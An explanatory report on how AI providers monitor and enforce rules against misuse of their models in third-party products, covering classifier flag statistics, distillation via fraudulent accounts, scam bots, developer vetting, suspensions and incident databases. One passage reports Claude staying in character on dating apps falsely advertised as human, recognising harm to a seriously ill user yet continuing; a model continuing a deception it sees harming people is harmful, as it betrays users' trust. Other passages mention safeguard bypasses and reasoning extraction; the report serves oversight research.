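This calculation wrongly assumes that false flags fall at random. Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless CVs, for example, so a recruitment product would collect far more than its share. Suppose 1,000 innocent accounts belong to products whose requests trigger an average of ten false flags per account. About 540 of them would have ten or more flags, and the 20 guilty accounts would be hard to pick out. A threshold of 25 flags would separate the two groups again, but the provider could choose that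 number only if it knew what ordinary traffic from such products looks like.

### Why developers' accounts are harder to judge

In the example, 5 per cent of an abusive account's requests broke the rules. The share is much smaller when one person abuses a legitimate product. Suppose a shop's customer-service bot sends a million requests, and 50 of them come from someone who is using it to write phishing emails. The account will get about 1,047 flags, compared with about 1,000 for an identical bot with no abuser, and chance alone can move that total by 60 in either direction. But if the developer attaches an identifier to each end user, the abuser stands out, with about 48 flags in perhaps 60 requests.

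Misuse is harder to detect when one operation spreads its requests over many accounts. If 1,000 accounts commit just one violation each, every account looks almost normal. The provider has to link the accounts first, for example through their payment details, and then count their flags together.

| Unit examined | Requests | Violations | Expected flags | Flags with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
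| Account used for misuse | 1,000 | 50 | 48 | 1 |
| Shop's account with one abuser | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,047 | 1,000 |
| The abuser alone | 60 | 50 | 48 | 0.06 |
| One of 1,000 linked accounts | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All 1,000 linked accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,949 | 1,000 |

Real operations do spread their traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used Claude's answers without permission to train their own models. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. OpenAI now bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

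Criminals also steal API keys from honest developers, so the misuse appears under the developer's account. In spring 2026 an activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. Banning the account in such a case would punish the victim and cut off the product's ordinary users.

Even when a provider has identified the right account, its text may not contain evidence of misuse. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders about romance scams, describe operations in which workers build intimacy with a victim over weeks of messages before pressing for an investment. A classifier given a single affectionate message cannot predict what the sender will request weeks later. The scammer may also make the final request without using the model.

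A system prompt can also mislead. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, though Claude played about three in four of the people in the feed. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep sending messages. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion product, which Claude may lawfully power. No single exchange revealed the deception, because it depended on the apps' promise to users that the people they met were human.

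Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. A classifier run on the reasoning might therefore have caught some exchanges whose visible text looked harmless. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic often detects through account signals, regardless of what the text says. A mystery shopper might have done no better than a classifier, because the studio hired real people to handle video calls.

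### The romance-scam bot

FrankonFraud's *Super-AI* (June 2025) described a Telegram bot that scammers were using to deceive their victims. The scammers typed a request and got an answer within seconds. Some asked for compliments to send to a victim, others for a face swap or a picture to prove that they had been in hospital. One wanted an English translation of a message telling a man called Peter that the writer missed their conversations, that he should rest more for his blood pressure, and that his daughter was beautiful.

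The channel displayed the scammers' requests, so any outsider who found it could see what the service was for. A provider that received only the message to Peter would have seen a request to translate some kind words.

After a lead from an independent researcher, Anthropic identified a bot that supported scams aimed at people in the United States, Japan and Korea. Anthropic found that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several companies' models. It advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies, and used other models to produce images. The text around the service was mostly in Chinese. Anthropic's 2025 report links to a FrankonFraud post about Super-AI.

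FrankonFraud's slides give a much larger figure, over 81,000 members, and the blog's undated post on ChatGPT scams gives over 131,000. These numbers can all be right, since many people join a channel and seldom use it, but they don't show how many victims there were.

Nobody has published how long the bot had been running. It was public knowledge about two months before Anthropic's report came out in August 2025, but Anthropic may have acted before it published. The case study does not explain how the bot's operator got access to Claude, and it mentions no ban. It is good evidence that an outsider can find a harmful product before the provider does, but it does not show how quickly a provider responds.

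Outsiders can also find such services by reading a product's code. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) reports an investigation by C4ADS, a US non-profit, and the Associated Press into software from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines named the tools they used, and C4ADS downloaded some of these tools to see which models they called. One translation app included a GPT-4 chatbot that helped users play a role, for example by remembering facts about a profession. Another tool, which managers used to monitor scam workers, could call more than 20 models and model services, including Claude, Gemini and Llama.

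Code analysis shows which models a tool can call, but only a provider could count how often it calls them. But a tool with 20 models to choose from can switch to another provider's model when one provider cuts it off, and the other providers wouldn't know about the ban unless that provider told them.

### What the threat reports cover

The main providers publish reports on the misuse they have found, and these vary greatly in how much they reveal about third-party products. OpenAI's recent reports are largely about people using ChatGPT itself. Both campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used ChatGPT accounts, as did the Russian campaign in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI found the Russian campaign after looking into AI-generated posts on social media, so the first clue came from outside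 its own logs.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different models for different parts of its work. The dating apps used Claude to hold the conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies for the hired workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Each provider would have seen only part of the operation, so Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies.

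Anthropic's reports contain the most information about services that one party builds and others use. In 2025 the company exposed a group that sold political influence to clients and used Claude to run more than 100 social media bot accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Over ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like light personal use. Kimi's customers had no reason to suspect that Anthropic was processing their data.

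Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of cooperating agents. Such a system is also a product built on a model, but the attacker often runs it, so the provider has no honest developer to ask for help.

Microsoft's best-known case concerns models it hosts for another company. Security Boulevard reports that in January 2025 Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that they had bypassed the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service.

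### How far the published cases can be trusted

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says those in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Publishing some cases also serves a provider's interests. For example, distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, can be a security risk, but it is also a commercial threat to the providers that report it. But Anthropic's reports also include much that reflects badly on the company, such as Claude staying in character with a seriously ill user.

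Anthropic's 2026 report leaves out many failures of third-party products. It covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. A toy bear that tells a six-year-old where to find matches fits none of these categories.

Counts of banned accounts are a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Readers cannot infer from that figure how many violators the company missed, and a rise the following year could mean more misuse or better detection. Several of the accounts could also belong to one operation, and a single account could have hundreds of end users.

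Detection delay is equally hard to establish because providers seldom report both when misuse began and when they first noticed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* comes closer than most. It describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July 2026, and the company published the case on 30 September. But the campaign may have begun earlier, and OpenAI does not say when it first noticed the activity.

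| Case | Published timing |
|---|---|
| North Korean accounts at Anthropic | Banned or abandoned before the first prompt |
| Virus research on a third-party platform | Request blocked at once; platform's earlier running time unknown |
| Activist using stolen keys | Campaign ran for a month |
| Extraction of OpenAI models' reasoning | About 12 weeks from first known activity to publication |
| Attacks on Vietnamese organisations | Nine-month campaign |
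| Romance-scam bot | Start unknown; public about two months before Anthropic's report |

A classifier can therefore stop a request within seconds while the product behind it goes unnoticed for months.

Providers can't easily measure how many violations they miss, either. In the example with 100 million requests, the classifier misses 50 violations among almost 99.9 million unflagged requests. A random sample of a million of those would contain half a violation on average, so even if staff read all of it, they would have only a poor estimate of the number missed.

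Planting test violations in the traffic would be cheaper, but it measures only how well the classifier catches misuse that the testers thought of. A provider could also check how many of the harmful services reported by outsiders it had already flagged. If outsiders reported 40 in a year and the provider had already flagged only ten, it was probably missing about three-quarters of the harmful services that outsiders can find.

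## Vetting developers and enforcing API terms

A provider can ask developers what their products do and whether they are for children, instead of inferring everything from traffic. Because the provider sells access under a contract, it can require developers to answer as a condition of sale, and it can cut off those who lie or break the rules.

### What providers ask at sign-up

For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG researchers signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to see what the companies would ask. Da Costa reports that they used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." According to Landymore, four of the companies asked only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

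The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic was the only company that had asked about minors. Its result isn't necessarily a failure, because Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards, and its question at least gave it a chance to learn that a toy was coming. Google's result is harder to defend, because Google bars developers from using its models in services for people under 18, and a company with "AI Toy" in its name still built the chatbot.

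PIRG tested whether a developer could get access, which is only the first of a provider's controls. The prototype was made in 15 minutes and was not a finished toy, and the press accounts don't describe how the companies would have reacted to weeks of real children's conversations.

PIRG's search of toys on sale found at least 20 advertised as using OpenAI's models, five advertised as using Google's, and some that named Anthropic or xAI. If the sellers' claims were true, the five Google toys would violate Google's terms however they behaved, but the OpenAI toys would violate OpenAI's terms only if they endangered children.

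OpenAI replied that its policies on minors apply to every developer who uses its API, and that it runs classifiers to help enforce them and acts against violators. Anthropic told NBC News that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC's request for comment. OpenAI's statement, as reported, addressed violations of its rules but did not explain why it asks developers so little beforehand.

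R.J. Cross of PIRG told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. OpenAI once collected something similar. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records an "App Review" process in March 2022. On 25 October that year, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after applying. On 9 November it dropped registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. Monitoring can catch developers who would have lied on a form, but it doesn't require honest developers to say what they are building.

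### Rules for products that children use

The providers' rules for developers often differ from their rules for people who use their own chatbots.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for developers' products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Children's products allowed, but they must not endanger minors or expose them to age-inappropriate content |
| Anthropic | 18 | Products for minors allowed with age-appropriate safeguards and disclosure of AI |
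| Google | 13 | No products aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use |
| xAI | 13 | The age limit in the consumer terms does not appear in the enterprise terms |

Google has the strictest rule but does not ask a question at sign-up. It may therefore learn less about toys than a more permissive company could, because honest toy makers will go elsewhere and less honest ones have a reason not to disclose their products. NBC News found that Anthropic does not show its additional guidelines on minors to developers who register as individuals instead of organisations, so someone who builds toys alone could accept the terms without seeing those guidelines.

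Cloud platforms can pass on a provider's rules. Databricks, a cloud platform for data and AI, reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. That edition took effect in October 2025, so it lacks the changes OpenAI made a year later. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes those changes as partly a clarification of its protections for children and teenagers.

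OpenAI's current policy prohibits exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, or promoting dangerous challenges or unhealthy dieting to them. The Kumma bear's talk about sex would clearly break these rules. Its directions for finding matches don't fit any of the specific items as clearly, so OpenAI would probably have to rely on its general ban on endangering anyone under 18, which it cited when it confirmed FoloToy's suspension to NPR. A general ban lets a provider act on harms it didn't foresee, but reviewers could easily disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it.

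Some rules depend on facts that API logs don't contain. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance, credit and employment without human review. If an insurer's customer-service bot rejects a claim, OpenAI may see the rejection but not whether an employee checked it before it was sent. OpenAI would have to ask the insurer for its review procedure or records of its reviews.

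### Checking who the developer is

A provider can rely more on a developer's answers if it knows who gave them. In April 2025 OpenAI described a check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models. The check required a government-issued identity document, and one document could verify one organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may lose access.

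OpenAI may also ask a business for its legal name, address, tax number and intended use of the models, and may check the answers against official registers. This could reveal that an applicant makes toys. But OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, features, models and programs, so a toy maker that uses none of these may never have to provide this information. A developer that fails verification keeps the access it already had.

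An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared OpenAI's verification check to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency firms follow to prevent money laundering. Another pointed out that it verifies organisations, not individual users. A fraudster can still use a verified shop's customer-service bot.

OpenAI vets some customers much more thoroughly. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a programme in which approval covers a particular organisation, project and model, and a developer who wants a more specialised model has to apply again. The developer must also list the network addresses that requests will come from before sending any to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI could ask toy makers to register each product in a similar way. Its checks currently depend on how powerful the model is, but a toy's danger depends largely on the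 user's age.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. A reseller needs this approval, but a toy maker that uses a model inside its product does not. The rule gives OpenAI a list of legitimate intermediaries and a simple reason to ban any others. But the published policy doesn't require approved intermediaries to identify their own customers, though OpenAI could make that a condition of approval.

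### Duties that developers take on

OpenAI and xAI both let business customers build the API into products for end users. The developer then takes on much of the responsibility for safety. Landymore reports that OpenAI had earlier said keeping minors safe was the toy companies' job.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers ban child sexual abuse material in their own terms, give users a visible way to report it, and compare uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known images. It also advises them to register with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children so that they can report what they find. Most of the checklist is advice rather than a condition of access. It would help the developer of an image app far more than the maker of a talking toy bear.

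OpenAI's *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard* also provides ready-made rules for filtering conversations with teenagers. These can save a well-meaning developer a lot of work, but a toy for six-year-olds would need stricter rules.

Some API terms are hard for developers to comply with because of what their product does. One version of OpenAI's *Business terms*, possibly not the current one, forbids developers to send OpenAI personal information about children under 13. The maker of a talking teddy bear can leave a child's name out of its system prompt, but it can't stop a six-year-old from telling the bear her name and where she lives. Unless the maker's software removes such details first, they go to OpenAI with the rest of the conversation.

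Providers can also reward compliance. OpenAI's *Service Terms* protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they disable or ignore the relevant safety features. This gives a company that publishes images or text a strong incentive to comply. Because the clause covers only intellectual property, it gives a toy maker no comparable incentive to keep its product from frightening a child.

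For monitoring, the most useful duty on developers would be to tell the provider when something goes wrong. OpenAI's child-safety guidance describes reports from users to the developer and from the developer to the authorities. A provider could add a clause requiring developers to forward serious complaints from parents within a few days, with the time of the conversation, so that the provider could find the text before deleting it.

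### Blocking one user instead of a product

End-user identifiers let a provider act against individual users of a product. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a product uses these identifiers and OpenAI suspects a user, it can hold back the answer while it runs further checks and send it only if they pass. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models. It currently restricts identifiers this way for suspicious biological or chemical activity.

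The developer is still responsible for keeping a blocked user from opening another account. It must also send the same identifier with each kind of request, because OpenAI doesn't carry identifiers between APIs or sessions. If a companion app attached identifiers to its text requests but left them off its image requests, OpenAI could not link the two.

Developers don't have to send OpenAI user identifiers, but if they send none, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for their whole organisation when its cybersecurity checks find enough suspicious activity. With identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers of its routing service can send identifiers through to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

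A developer can defeat the system by inventing a new user identifier for every request, so that no user builds up a record. The provider could notice this, since 100,000 requests from 100,000 users who never return would look odd.

When the product itself is at fault, the provider needs to correct or suspend the developer rather than block individual user identifiers. If a toy bear gives a child instructions for lighting a match, blocking the child's identifier cuts off that one bear but leaves the others unchanged.

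### Warning, suspension and appeal

OpenAI normally warns a developer before a full suspension. Under the process it introduced with GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past the deadline, which is usually seven days away, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

A week is reasonable for a shop that has to find one abusive user among thousands. It is less suitable for fraudsters, who can use the time to move to another provider, or for a toy that is already talking to children. OpenAI doesn't always have to wait, because it reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people.

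OpenAI's developer documentation describes safety cases that a developer's software can retrieve. Each case is marked as a warning or a deactivation, is linked to an identifier, and sometimes includes a reason. A developer could use these notices to find the relevant conversation in its own logs, which may hold the only copy if the developer has zero data retention with OpenAI.

OpenAI lets developers appeal enforcement decisions. Cybersecurity restrictions can last seven days, and a developer who needs access sooner has to contact support. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A block on an end user can last much longer, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A researcher blocked by mistake might therefore need a new identifier from the developer, but OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users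 from getting new ones.

### What a suspension achieves

Suspending a developer's account can work faster than a product recall. When a provider cuts off a toy maker, every toy bear that depends on the account loses the model at once, including those already sold. Removing the bear from shops only prevents new sales.

The provider's leverage is harder to measure. FoloToy removed its bear from its website within a day of PIRG's report, so the bad publicity may have influenced the company as much as OpenAI's suspension did.

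FoloToy also had another supplier, Mistral, whose model had explained how to light a match. A provider that suspends a toy maker may therefore push it towards a model with weaker safeguards. The provider also stops receiving the toy's conversations, so it can no longer tell whether the product has improved. If the developer means well, it may be better to keep the account open under conditions, such as a stricter filter and a new test by outsiders. Providers should still suspend a developer who built the product to do harm.

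Some banned developers come back, as the operator of the life-science platform did within days of Anthropic's ban. Nobody outside the companies knows whether FoloToy also came back. Requiring a separate identity document for each organisation makes a return harder, but only where the provider asks for one, and a company with several directors could use another director's document.

Providers can often act on grounds that are easier to prove than harm. OpenAI can block an account for offering access outside its supported countries, and it can act against an unapproved reseller without showing what the reseller's customers did. A provider could also suspend a developer for giving a false answer at sign-up. If a developer had said its product was not for children and PIRG then found it in a toy shop, the provider could suspend the account without having to prove that the product's advice endangered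 children.

How much a suspension harms innocent users depends on the product. A child may lose a favourite toy, or someone may suddenly lose a companion app they rely on. Suspending a bigger product hurts more people and loses the provider more revenue, so large developers may well get more warnings than small ones.

### Reading counts of bans and appeals

Anthropic counted 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, and OpenAI reportedly carried out mass bans of linked accounts. Neither disclosure shows how many of the accounts belonged to developers or how many products stopped working.

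Separating developers from individual users in ban counts matters because banning one developer can affect many people. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, of which 9,900 belong to individual users and 100 to developers with 1,000 end users each. Developers account for 1 per cent of the bans, but their end users make up 100,000 of the 109,900 people affected, or 91 per cent.

Appeal figures need similar care. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 bans were mistakes. If 200 of the wrongly banned account holders and 800 of the others appeal, and the provider reinstates 150 of those 200, it could report that it overturned 15 per cent of appeals or 1.5 per cent of bans. The true rate of mistakes is 5 per cent. The 1.5 per cent figure is too low mainly because 300 of the wrongly banned account holders never appealed.

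A provider would have to publish figures for bans, appeals and reinstatements separately for developers and consumers, along with the reason for each ban, to make them useful for judging API enforcement. It could also have different reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans to estimate how many mistaken ones nobody appealed.

### Who pays for stricter vetting

Requiring more from every developer can block some who try to comply. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported submitting an identity document and a live selfie, seeing a message that verification had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected". The developer had no way to retry and so could not use GPT-5. According to a reply in another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, support could not reset a failed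 verification either. OpenAI's current help page indicates that developers may be able to retry or appeal in some cases, but staff still can't override a result by hand.

Vetting also puts developers' privacy at risk. One developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* cancelled a recurring payment and decided to look for another provider because they were tired of handing over identity documents that later leaked. People with problems are the most likely to post on a support forum, so these threads show what can go wrong but not how often. Vetting is also harder for a solo developer, who may have only one document and one chance to submit it, than for a large company whose lawyers can handle the paperwork.

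Most of these complaints are about proving identity. Asking developers who will use their product is much easier and doesn't require a passport. Suppose a provider gets 100,000 new developer accounts a month, and 100 of them are for children's products. Spending ten minutes reviewing each application would take about 16,700 hours a month, the work of more than 100 full-time staff. If the provider instead asked each applicant whether children will use the product, and 80 of the 100 answered truthfully while 1 per cent of everyone else ticked "yes" by mistake, it would have about 1,080 applications to review. That would take about 180 hours a month, slightly more than one person's work.

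A provider that asked the question would still miss developers who lie, but it would find well-meaning toy makers, whose failures are the hardest to find in its logs. Once the provider knows that an account belongs to a toy, it can apply a filter suited to young children, send the developer the right guidance and buy the toy to test it. It might still prefer not to ask, because knowing that its model is in a toy will make it harder to blame the toy maker when something goes wrong.

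Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants providers to keep their models out of children's products altogether. A ban would be simpler to state than a set of safeguards, but someone would still have to check which products exist. Google already bans this use, yet some toys claim to use its models.

Identity checks matter more after a ban, when the provider has to recognise a developer who tries to return. A provider could therefore ask every developer whether their product is for children, and require identity documents only from those who answer "yes", apply to resell access or have lost an account. Most small developers would face one extra question, and toy makers would have to identify themselves before their products reached children.

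## Incident databases and legally required incident reports

When a product harms someone despite a provider's checks, the case may appear in a public incident database or in a report to a government office. Databases can cover products that no provider monitors, including those built on open-weight models. But a case enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and publishes an account of it.

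### From a news story to a record

If a local newspaper reported that a six-year-old burned her hand after a talking toy bear told her where to find matches, a reader could send the story to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which invites people to submit a case even if they aren't sure it qualifies. The submission form asks for the article's URL, title, author, publication date and full text.

An editor then has to decide whether the story describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports, which are source documents, from incidents, which are the AIID editors' short summaries of events. A second newspaper's article about the burn, or a lawsuit a year later, becomes another report on the same incident.

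A new incident must be a specific event with an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. It must also involve harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. The burn would qualify, and so would a case where a parent took the matches away in time, because someone outside the system prevented the injury. Editors would usually leave the case out if the bear's own filter had stopped the answer.

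These rules can exclude problems found by mystery shopping. Under them, editors normally leave out errors that occur only in testing, or file them as an "issue", a hazard that has not yet led to harm. PIRG's conversations with the Kumma bear could therefore fall outside the incident count, although FoloToy took the bear off sale because of them. Editors have been less strict in practice. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the 12 matching AIID incidents from 2025 were safety tests.

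The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects news automatically. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. AIM handles duplicates less well than a careful editor would, because it analyses articles in a rolling four-day window. If the family in the example sued six months after the burn, AIM could count the lawsuit as a second incident.

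The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accepts submissions from the public, and its editors curate the entries. Its scope is wider than the AIID's and includes job losses and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

| Database | How cases arrive | Size | Duplicates |
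|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit documents and editors write the record | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | Later articles join the existing incident |
| AIM | Software collects and sorts news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | Articles more than four days apart may count as separate events |
| AIAAIC | People submit cases and editors curate them | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | Left to the editors |

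The sizes are hard to compare because the databases overlap and define incidents differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in September 2026 and counted 9,001 incidents from 2016 onwards, after removing duplicates and AIM events without actual harm. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, so well over a thousand were probably in AIAAIC but not in the AIID. The other 6,129 were only in AIM.

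None of this work has secure funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports AIM. In 2024, the research centre CSET wrote in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that incident databases relied mainly on reports from citizens, volunteer data entry, and irregular donations.

### Naming both the product and the model

For monitoring third-party products, the most useful incident record names both the product and the model it runs on. Records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can name both. For an incident involving a toy bear that runs on a foundation model, for example, editors can list the toy maker and the model's provider as developers, and the bear and the model as systems.

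However, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from a system's style or from which models are most common. If the newspaper doesn't name the bear's model, the record shouldn't either. The rule is sensible because a wrong guess could blame a provider that had nothing to do with the toy, but it means that details missing from the news are also missing from the database. Editors also don't have to add missing systems to older records.

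There is no good published figure for the share of incident records that name both a product and the separate supplier of its model. Allmendinger and colleagues come closest, because their coding scheme has a separate field for the supplier of a component, such as the model inside another company's product. When they added these suppliers to their analysis of 1,901 incidents, they gained only 53 more. That analysis covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator, so it misses many cases in which a privately held company supplied the model. Someone could still calculate the share by using the coding scheme to count the records that name both.

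Many incident records don't name the AI's provider or deployer. Neither was named in 1,706 (45 per cent) of the 3,828 merged incidents that involved deliberate misuse.

Allmendinger and colleagues also print seven records in detail, which can serve only as illustrations. Only one clearly concerns a product built on another company's foundation model. That product is My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that Snap built with OpenAI's technology. The printed labels list Snap as both provider and deployer and do not mention OpenAI, so someone searching them for failures of OpenAI's models would miss this record.

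A missing model name also limits how editors can link similar failures. AIID editors can mark an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. If the system is unknown in either case, they normally use a looser link. Two toys could give children the same dangerous advice because they run on the same model, and the database would not show that they share it.

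Even a complete record would contain little about the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about an agent's tools. An investigator would need the toy maker's system prompt and the conversation to tell whether the model, the prompt or a broken filter was at fault.

### Which harms get in

For a case to enter a database, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database's operators must then find the report and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues compare this process to a funnel. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, only one in 64 would become a record.

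The stages make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral has a good chance of being recorded. A companion app that slowly makes lonely people more dependent on it has a much smaller chance, especially if its users don't speak English. Companies also rarely report their own failures. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings.

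The AIID also depends on a small group of contributors. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters accounted for more than 70 per cent of the incidents.

Submitters' habits affect the data. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a conversation in which one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got.

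AIM involves less human selection than the AIID but includes more duplicates and articles about general trends. For the same question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching AIM incidents in the United States in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general-trend articles, three individual cases remained, compared with six in the AIID for the same year. AIM's raw count therefore overstated the number of separate cases in it about 25-fold.

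### How late a record is

The delay before an incident enters a database has three parts: the time from harm to discovery, from discovery to publication, and from publication to entry. Published figures mostly combine the first two. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date a database listed for the incident, the median gap was 117 days. A quarter of the gaps were five days or shorter, and a quarter were 485 days or longer.

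For half of these incidents, therefore, at least 117 days passed before the listed date. By then OpenAI and Google would normally have deleted the conversation from their API logs, so a database record would usually come too late for a provider to look up what its model said.

The 117 days may not be typical of all incidents, because fewer than half of the merged records include the date the harm began. AIID editors list the date of the harmful event, not the date the record was entered, and use a lawsuit or publication date if they can't find the event's date. A record dated by its first news article will therefore appear to have no delay, even if the harm began long before.

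The first part of the delay is probably the hardest to shorten. Automated monitoring helps, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those were mostly technical faults that engineers were looking for. A parent may take much longer to realise that a toy has given bad advice.

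For the last part, AIM's automatic collection should take days at most. For the AIID, a volunteer has to notice the article and an editor has to process it. Its form has fields for the publication date and the date the submitter downloaded the text, so researchers could estimate this delay from the difference.

A single record can blur these dates, as the one for Snap's chatbot My AI shows. Snap launched My AI in February 2023. According to the record, testers at the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, found in April that it gave inappropriate advice in reply to messages from minors. On 15 August, My AI posted a strange image to Snapchat's Stories feature. Users noticed the image themselves, and Snap blamed a glitch.

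The bad advice was therefore discovered within about two months of launch, while users spotted the glitch almost at once. But a single record covers both problems, and Allmendinger and colleagues date it 15 August. An analyst who used that date for when My AI's advice to minors first caused concern would be off by about four months. Snap's next quarterly report to investors, on 25 October, was the first to disclose that its AI products might produce harmful outputs.

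### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since a company may know about a harm that never reaches the news. As of December 2026, the main rules are in the EU and California, and few of them apply to an ordinary third-party product.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, so for a toy this would be the toy maker, not the company that trained the model. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business can also take on a provider's duties by putting its own brand on someone else's system or repurposing it for a high-risk use.

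A serious incident is one that leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The company has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident, but it doesn't have to report near misses.

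A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, until 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. It is less clear whether companies already have to file reports under Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements but applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

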